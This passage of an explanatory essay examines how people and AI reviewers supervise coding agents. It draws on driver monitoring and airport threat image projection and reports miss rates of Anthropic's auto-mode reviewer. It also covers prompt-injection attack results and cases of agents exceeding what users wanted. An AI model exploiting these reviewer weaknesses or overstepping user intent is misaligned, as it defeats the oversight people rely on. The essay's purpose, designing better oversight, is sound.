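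Some invented numbers illustrate how much coverage a designer can afford to give up. If 300 prompts cover every harmful action and the user catches 10% of them, the prompts stop 10% of the harmful actions. If five prompts cover 70% of the harmful actions and the user catches 80% of those, they stop

$$0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$$

The 80% figure is optimistic. At the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, users would stop about 7% of harmful actions with the 300 prompts and about 12% with the five. Fewer prompts still do better, but even with five, almost nine in ten harmful actions would get through. Cutting the number of prompts gives users time to read them, but the designer also has to give users a reason to read them.

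Asking fewer questions also protects against an attacker who tries to tire the user out. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the agent asks about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it asks about 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the user starts to tire.

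Commercial agents have mostly not found a middle ground between asking too often and asking too little. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five of them in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let the AI approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user, so people who believed they were approving everything couldn't know what they had missed.

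### Showing what the command will do

Even an attentive user can't judge a request that leaves out important information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on tasks in which an agent might do harm. With five systems that judged requests only from their text, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks, not much better than the 19.7% with no approval. With CAPER, a system that also received a report of each command's effects, harm occurred in 6.7%. The text-only systems missed harm that the command's text didn't show, as in the earlier example of the build command that copied a private key.

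The effects report also reduced false alarms. With it, CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 1.0% of safe ones. Without it, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. These approvers were AI systems, so we can't use the figures to predict how people would do, but a person who sees only the command also lacks the information in the report.

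The programmer whose agent was about to reset the online shop's database should therefore see a prompt that starts with the effect: "This will permanently delete every order in the live shop." The command can go underneath.

### Presence, comprehension and detection

Once the prompt contains the right information, the designer has to choose what the user must do to get past it.

| | Presence check | Comprehension check | Detection check |
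|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Clicks to continue | States what the action will change | Refuses a planted error |
| What passing shows | Somebody was there | The user knew one fact about this action | The user caught this particular error |
| How to pass without supervising well | Click from habit | Guess, or copy the answer | Recognise the fake, or refuse everything |
| Main cost | Very little | Time and irritation | Trust, and a lot of data |

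A presence check is enough when the only worry is that the user has left. Most approval prompts check only for presence, even though their designers intended them to check for more.

A comprehension check for the shop's database could be the question "Which database will this reset?", with the test copy, the shared rehearsal copy and the live shop as options. This tests whether the user knows the fact that makes the command dangerous. "Do you understand this command?" would be useless, because users would say yes whether or not they understood it. A user who guesses will be right a third of the time. The order of the options should change so that users don't learn to click the same position. If the prompt displays the answer in the same words, users can match the words without thinking about them.

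Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking more open questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These are harder to answer from habit, but harder to mark. The paper surveys earlier research and makes proposals, but does not test the questions on people supervising agents. It also cites early evidence that people may dislike systems that keep them from relying too heavily on AI. Any comprehension question is also limited to what its designer thought to ask. For example, a programmer may know that the command resets the live database but approve it because they wrongly believe a backup exists.

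Detection checks come closest to testing a supervisor's job of catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries", and propose that a user who misses them should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest watching ordinary work for signs that a user may have stopped reading requests, such as spending less time on each one while approving just as many, or spending no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. These signs are easy to collect but can mislead, because experts also get faster with practice. Only a test with a known error can show whether a fast user is skilled or careless.

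### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors for years. The software in an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image.

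The practice, called threat image projection, is used to measure how well screeners detect threats and to make threats less rare. Making them less rare should improve detection, because rare threats are easier to miss.

At one European airport, screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's planted-image score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half, which would take a screener from the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%.

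The planted images were easier to spot than the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of the planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners, or tracking one screener over time, than for estimating how many real threats screeners miss.

They also require a lot of data. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Researchers often want at least 0.7 for a first indication, and 0.8 or more if the score has consequences for the person. At this airport, reaching 0.7 took 93 to 189 planted images per screener, depending on the half-year, and reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324. The number needed rose over time because most screeners came to catch around nine in ten planted images, which left little difference between them to measure.

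Reliability changed with the number of images almost exactly as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If a test with 100 planted errors has a reliability of 0.7, a test with ten would have a reliability of about 0.19. More than four-fifths of the variance in users' scores on the shorter test would then be due to chance.

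### Seven out of ten

A manager might still want to know how good one particular user is. Suppose the user catches seven of ten planted errors. If the user's true catch rate is *p*, and each planted error is an independent test of it, the chance of catching at least seven is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

The chance of catching seven *or more* of the ten errors falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 35%. The chance of catching seven *or fewer* falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 93%. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 35% to 93%, so the person might miss most errors or hardly any. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

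With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60–79%. A single user may take years to see 100 planted errors, especially if the designer has cut prompts to a handful a day. Ten colleagues can reach that total much sooner between them, but the result then describes the team rather than any one member.

The catch rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests that the user refuses, because someone who refuses everything catches every planted error but gets no work done. The airport data from the system Buser and colleagues studied lacks a comparable figure, because the system did not record false alarms separately from bags that actually broke a rule.

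### What planted errors cost

A planted error must never be able to execute. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. This is safer than sending a real harmful command and relying on something else to block it. The software should also reveal the test as soon as the user answers, or the user may start warning colleagues and changing passwords.

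Users may learn to recognise the fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the ratings implied that 34% of such images looked unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through a shoe, and others lay in places where no terrorist would put them. The share was 65% for threats on loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, found visual flaws in about one image in six but only a small effect on detection.

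A planted request to erase the whole computer while the agent is fixing a spelling mistake is as unrealistic as a gun on top of a purse. A better planted error fits the task, such as a test command that contains the address of the live database instead of the test one. Designers could adapt such errors from real accidents. Even so, Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands although they were clearly dangerous, so users who aren't reading will miss unrealistic errors too.

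Users may also come to treat every alarming request as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted. Similarly, a programmer who refuses a request and learns that it was genuine might conclude that it was harmless and approve it when the agent tries again. The message that identifies a request as genuine should make clear that it could still be dangerous.

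Planting errors is also a form of deception, and employers can use the results to decide pay or dismissals. Telling users in advance that some requests will be fake, but not which ones, removes much of the deception. The airport screeners' scores predicted their performance in covert tests even though they knew about the monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such data amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people worried about their scores may try to improve them at the expense of supervision. An employer who wants accurate results should keep individual scores out of performance reviews.

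Someone also has to collect the results. In 2016 GAO, the US federal government's auditor, found that airports had not been sending all their planted-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the security agency's ability to use the results to improve training.

### A design for a coding agent

The table shows one possible design for a team of ten programmers who use a coding agent every day. No one has tested the whole design, and some parts have stronger support than others.

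| Part | Choice | Evidence or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Deleting data that has no backup, changing a live system, sending data outside the company, spending money, or widening the agent's own access | Practitioners report checking risky requests more carefully; the exact list is conjecture |
| Number | About five prompts per user per day | Evidence that catch rates are lower late in long sessions; "five" is conjecture |
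| Display | The effect in plain words, then the command | Evidence from AI approvers only |
| Question | One multiple-choice question about the most dangerous effect | Conjecture |
| Reset rule | A correct answer approves one action and nothing after it | Evidence from cars, where a fifth-of-a-second glance could restart Ford's timer |
| Timeout | The agent waits, and the request expires after an hour | Conjecture |
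| Planted errors | One per user every two working days, announced in general but not individually | Evidence from airports that they can measure detection; the rate is conjecture |
| Penalty | After two misses in the last five, a break, and a colleague approves risky actions for the rest of the day | Conjecture |
| Measures | Planted errors caught, harmless requests refused, time per answer, and damage from any cause | The statistics are standard; whether better scores mean less damage is unknown |

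For the programmer with the discount codes, the agent would run the tests, edit the file and install the library without asking. Its first request would be the one to reset the database, which was the twelfth in the original example. The agent would say that the command deletes the live shop's orders and ask which database the programmer means to reset. If the programmer picks the test copy, the agent has caught the misunderstanding before any harm is done, and it should cancel the command and explain why.

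Silence never counts as approval, but the agent can continue work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. The request expires because a command that was harmless when the agent asked may affect different data later. If the triggers produce far more than five prompts a day, the team should reduce the agent's access before asking people to read more.

The penalty is mild because the evidence against any one user will be weak. A good supervisor who catches 80% of planted errors will still miss at least two of five about 26% of the time. One who catches only 30% will do so about 97% of the time. The rule finds most of the people who have stopped reading, but it also inconveniences many who haven't. That is acceptable when the penalty is a coffee break and a second opinion, but it wouldn't be if the result went on a disciplinary record.

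At this rate, the team encounters 100 planted errors in about four weeks, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points and to notice if the rate collapses. Finding out whether the comprehension question helps takes longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the team needs about 93 planted errors with the question and 93 with a plain "approve" button, which takes about seven and a half weeks. Each programmer should use both versions, in random order, because the ten programmers differ too much for a fair comparison between two groups of five. If the question doesn't raise the catch rate, or raises it only because people refuse more requests overall, including harmless ones, the team should drop it to save the programmers time.

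## Limiting the damage when nobody is watching

Even a well-designed attention check will miss some lapses, so designers also have to plan what the car or the agent does during them. In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called monitoring "only one approach" to keeping drivers engaged. It considered automation that keeps drivers involved a stronger approach, because telling them to pay attention has had limited effect. It also wanted protections that work when the driver isn't watching, such as lower maximum speeds and automatic braking that stays on.

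### Steering that the driver shares

In some partly automated cars, the automatic steering switches off when the driver turns the wheel. With shared steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while the automation keeps helping. Carmakers usually do this by making the automation yield to a lighter push, which makes the steering somewhat less precise.

*The Rules of Engagement* (Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, 2024), which the NTSB cites on this point, proposes a way for the driver and the car to share the steering without losing precision. The same engineers' earlier paper on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, explains how it works. Conventional software adds the driver's turning force to the automation's, so the more firmly the car holds its lane, the harder the driver has to push. The engineers' software instead converts the driver's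 push into a new target steering angle and holds it.

Steering this precise could encourage drivers to rely on it too much, so the engineers made the automation stop centring the car when it is near the centre of the lane and the driver applies no force. It helps again once the driver steers. A driver who lets go soon feels the car drift, although a separate system still keeps it from leaving the lane.

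Six people tested this on a straight kilometre of road at 50 km/h. The engineers measured how much power each driver put into the wheel, which is

$$P = T\omega$$

where *T* is the driver's torque and *ω* is how fast the wheel turns. Drivers put in more power than with ordinary automatic steering and less than when steering by themselves, so they were doing part of the work. But they had instructions to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, so the test couldn't show whether they would otherwise have let go. It also included no hazards. The engineers, who work for the steering manufacturer JTEKT, suggest that such steering calls the need for driver monitoring into question. Their test is much too small to support that.

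In a larger study, *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) asked owners what they would do in highway situations shown on video. At the time, Ford and Nissan systems allowed shared steering, while Tesla and GM systems did not. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. According to the IIHS, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than owners without it to say they would stay hands-free while passing, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving.

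Most owners believed their car allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so the difference probably didn't come from knowing how the system worked. Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if they have to turn the automation back on each time. That is plausible, but the owners were only reporting what they would do, and they had also chosen different brands of car.

The Fords in both fatal crashes already had shared steering. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and that the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. Shared steering can do little for a driver who has let go of the wheel because the car allows it.

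### Limits on roads and speed

Limiting automation to suitable roads protects even a sleeping driver from hazards that those roads don't have. If Autopilot had worked only on highways without intersections, it would not have been steering when the truck turned across the road in Williston. After that crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop their systems from working in conditions they were not designed for. Ford limits its hands-free mode this way, but not its hands-required mode.

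Both BlueCruise crashes happened on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. Ford can exclude intersections from its map, but it can't predict where a car will break down. The Philadelphia work zone had narrower lanes and a sharper curve than usual, yet it was still within BlueCruise's limits.

Limiting a car's speed shortens the distance it needs to stop. Ford offers a cruise control that follows the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the cruise control to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. At that setting, the Ford in Philadelphia could have been travelling at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. In San Antonio, where the car was about 5 mph over the limit, even a strict setting would have made little difference. Hands-required BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB called clearly excessive.

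### Braking without the driver

Automatic emergency braking is the last protection when neither the driver nor the automation has responded to a hazard. Ford lets drivers turn it off while BlueCruise is steering, and in April 2026 the NTSB asked the company to prevent this in new cars. The request is sensible, but it would not have changed either crash, because the braking system was on both times and did nothing.

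In Philadelphia, the car's sensors first detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 49 feet away. The detection probably came from radar alone, and the software's confidence in it was too low to trigger braking. Radar can register a bridge as an obstacle, so carmakers are wary of having cars brake hard based on radar alone.

A federal rule will require better automatic braking on most new cars from September 2029. The cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, day or night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much the car must slow down.

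The NTSB calculated what this could mean for a crash like the one in San Antonio. It assumed that the brakes would take 0.2 seconds to reach full force and then slow the car at 1 g. A car at 62 mph would have to start braking 146 feet before the obstacle to avoid it. If a car at 74 mph started braking at the same point, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph.

A simple version of the calculation treats the first 0.2 seconds as no braking at all. For a car at speed *v* that starts braking at distance *D*, with a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the impact speed is

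$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

This gives 42 mph, close to the NTSB's figure. Going only 12 mph faster turns a near miss into a collision at about 40 mph, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 74 mph still greatly reduces the risk of injury. In a study of rear-end crashes cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

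The rule doesn't guarantee this benefit. A car at 74 mph that started braking 50 feet from the obstacle would also comply, and by the same formula it would hit at about 68 mph. The injury figures are also a poor guide to what would have happened in Philadelphia, where one victim was on foot. Braking combined with a strict speed limit would have mattered more there. The new rule would have required a car traveling at 45 mph to stop before reaching the Elantra.

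### Containing a software agent

A designer can limit an agent in similar ways. The table shows how four such measures apply to the case of the programmer whose agent was about to reset an online shop's live database.

| Measure | What it protects if the programmer isn't watching | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent has no password for the live database, so the reset fails | Everything the agent needs for the task |
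| Isolated workspace | The agent resets a copy of the database | Any outside system the workspace connects to |
| Delayed or reversible actions | The shop can restore the orders from a backup | Leaked passwords, and damage found after the backup expires |
| Safe pause | The reset waits until the programmer answers | Actions the agent doesn't ask about |

The first row gives the strongest protection, but it is hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested how well AI models predict this. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, which would have made those tasks fail. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but left more risk from unnecessary permissions. The stricter model also granted some permissions that its tasks didn't need, notably to read databases.

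Users who keep running into limits tend to widen them. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

Programmers also write security rules into the instructions that an agent reads, but the agent may not follow them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such rules with the controls built into Claude Code. An automated count estimated that these controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but human checks showed that this was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the controls don't inspect.

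A sandbox, or isolated workspace, avoids some of these problems because the agent works on a copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The agent can fix the discount codes in a test copy of the database, but publishing the repair to the live shop requires access outside the sandbox.

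Reversible actions are the easiest to leave unsupervised. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can edit a project's files without a safety review, partly because programmers usually keep earlier versions. But those versions include only work the programmer has saved to the project's history. Anthropic later made its software check for unsaved changes before running commands that could discard them. A delay, such as holding an email for ten minutes, gives the user a similar chance to undo a mistake, but only if they look in time.

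### Letting software review the agent

The main alternative to human attention is a second AI system that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic made Claude Code's version, auto mode, the default for several plans in August 2026, and by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs without a user present still start in manual mode.

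Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project freely. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to an AI reviewer. A quick first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't influence the decision.

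If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends. The limit matters because repeated attempts give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

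$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

Anthropic has published several measures of how often the reviewer is wrong.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Missed 11% |
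| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

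An independent test focused on this weakness had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the experiment, which gave Claude Code 128 versions of four routine maintenance tasks, many with vague instructions. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. The test used an older model, and another AI model did much of the grading, with some human checks. The result is a good reason not to give an unsupervised agent vague instructions, though the 81% is not an estimate for everyday work.

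The reviewer still blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, far more than the 13.6% that the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused. It blocked 800 of these commands that the testers approved, and they refused six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either the reviewer or the testers rejected would have raised the rate only to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

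OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read, each repeated ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because without a reviewer only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's does.

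### What users can control

Michael and Roesner described a choice between many prompts and an AI reviewer that users barely control, and this choice took a different form in each of the five commercial agents they compared. Codex let users turn Auto-review on and off, but only for all tools at once. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no such permissions and could open the user's Gmail without asking. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, didn't let users withdraw its access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access.

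They also reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from researchers. Many required little effort from users, expressed permissions in precise formal rules, or enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents allowed this to some extent.

The comparison is limited because Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the companies' software, and the products have changed since they were tested. Claude Code wasn't one of the five, though Michael and Roesner saw the same trade-off in its auto mode. That judgment seems slightly harsh, because users can write rules that apply before the AI reviewer considers an action, such as a rule that blocks a particular command outright. But few people will know in advance which commands to block.

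### Better supervisors or fewer decisions

Some researchers want to improve human supervision. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents make important actions easier to review and show whether the user can undo them. They also want agents to distinguish a user who rejects one command from a user who rejects the whole approach, and not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. On this view, Anthropic's testers did badly partly because they had nothing at stake and the prompts were bad. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

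The opposing view is that very few people review so carefully, and that better prompts won't change this enough. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer makes it possible to estimate how careful they would have to be. It misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour, sending every flagged action to the user would mean about 17 questions an hour. If the user catches a fraction *p* of the dangerous ones, the share that gets through is

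$$1 - 0.934p$$

To match auto mode's 17% miss rate, the user would have to catch about 89% of them. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, about 87% of the dangerous actions would get through. These figures are rough because they depend on the same 52 cases, but real users would need a catch rate several times the testers' to do as well as auto mode.

The case for automated review is therefore strong for routine actions. It is weaker when an action is obviously dangerous and the question is whether the user wanted it. The AI reviewer tends to get this question wrong. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user often knows the answer immediately, so it seems sensible for software to decide whether an action is dangerous and for the user to confirm the few dangerous ones they haven't clearly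 requested. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, and it would work only if the software asked whenever the user's wishes were unclear.

Somebody has to be there to answer even a few questions from the agent, and auto mode makes it easier to be away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the online shop, it would be safer still to keep the live database's password from the agent. A programmer who wants to reset the database can still type the command by hand.
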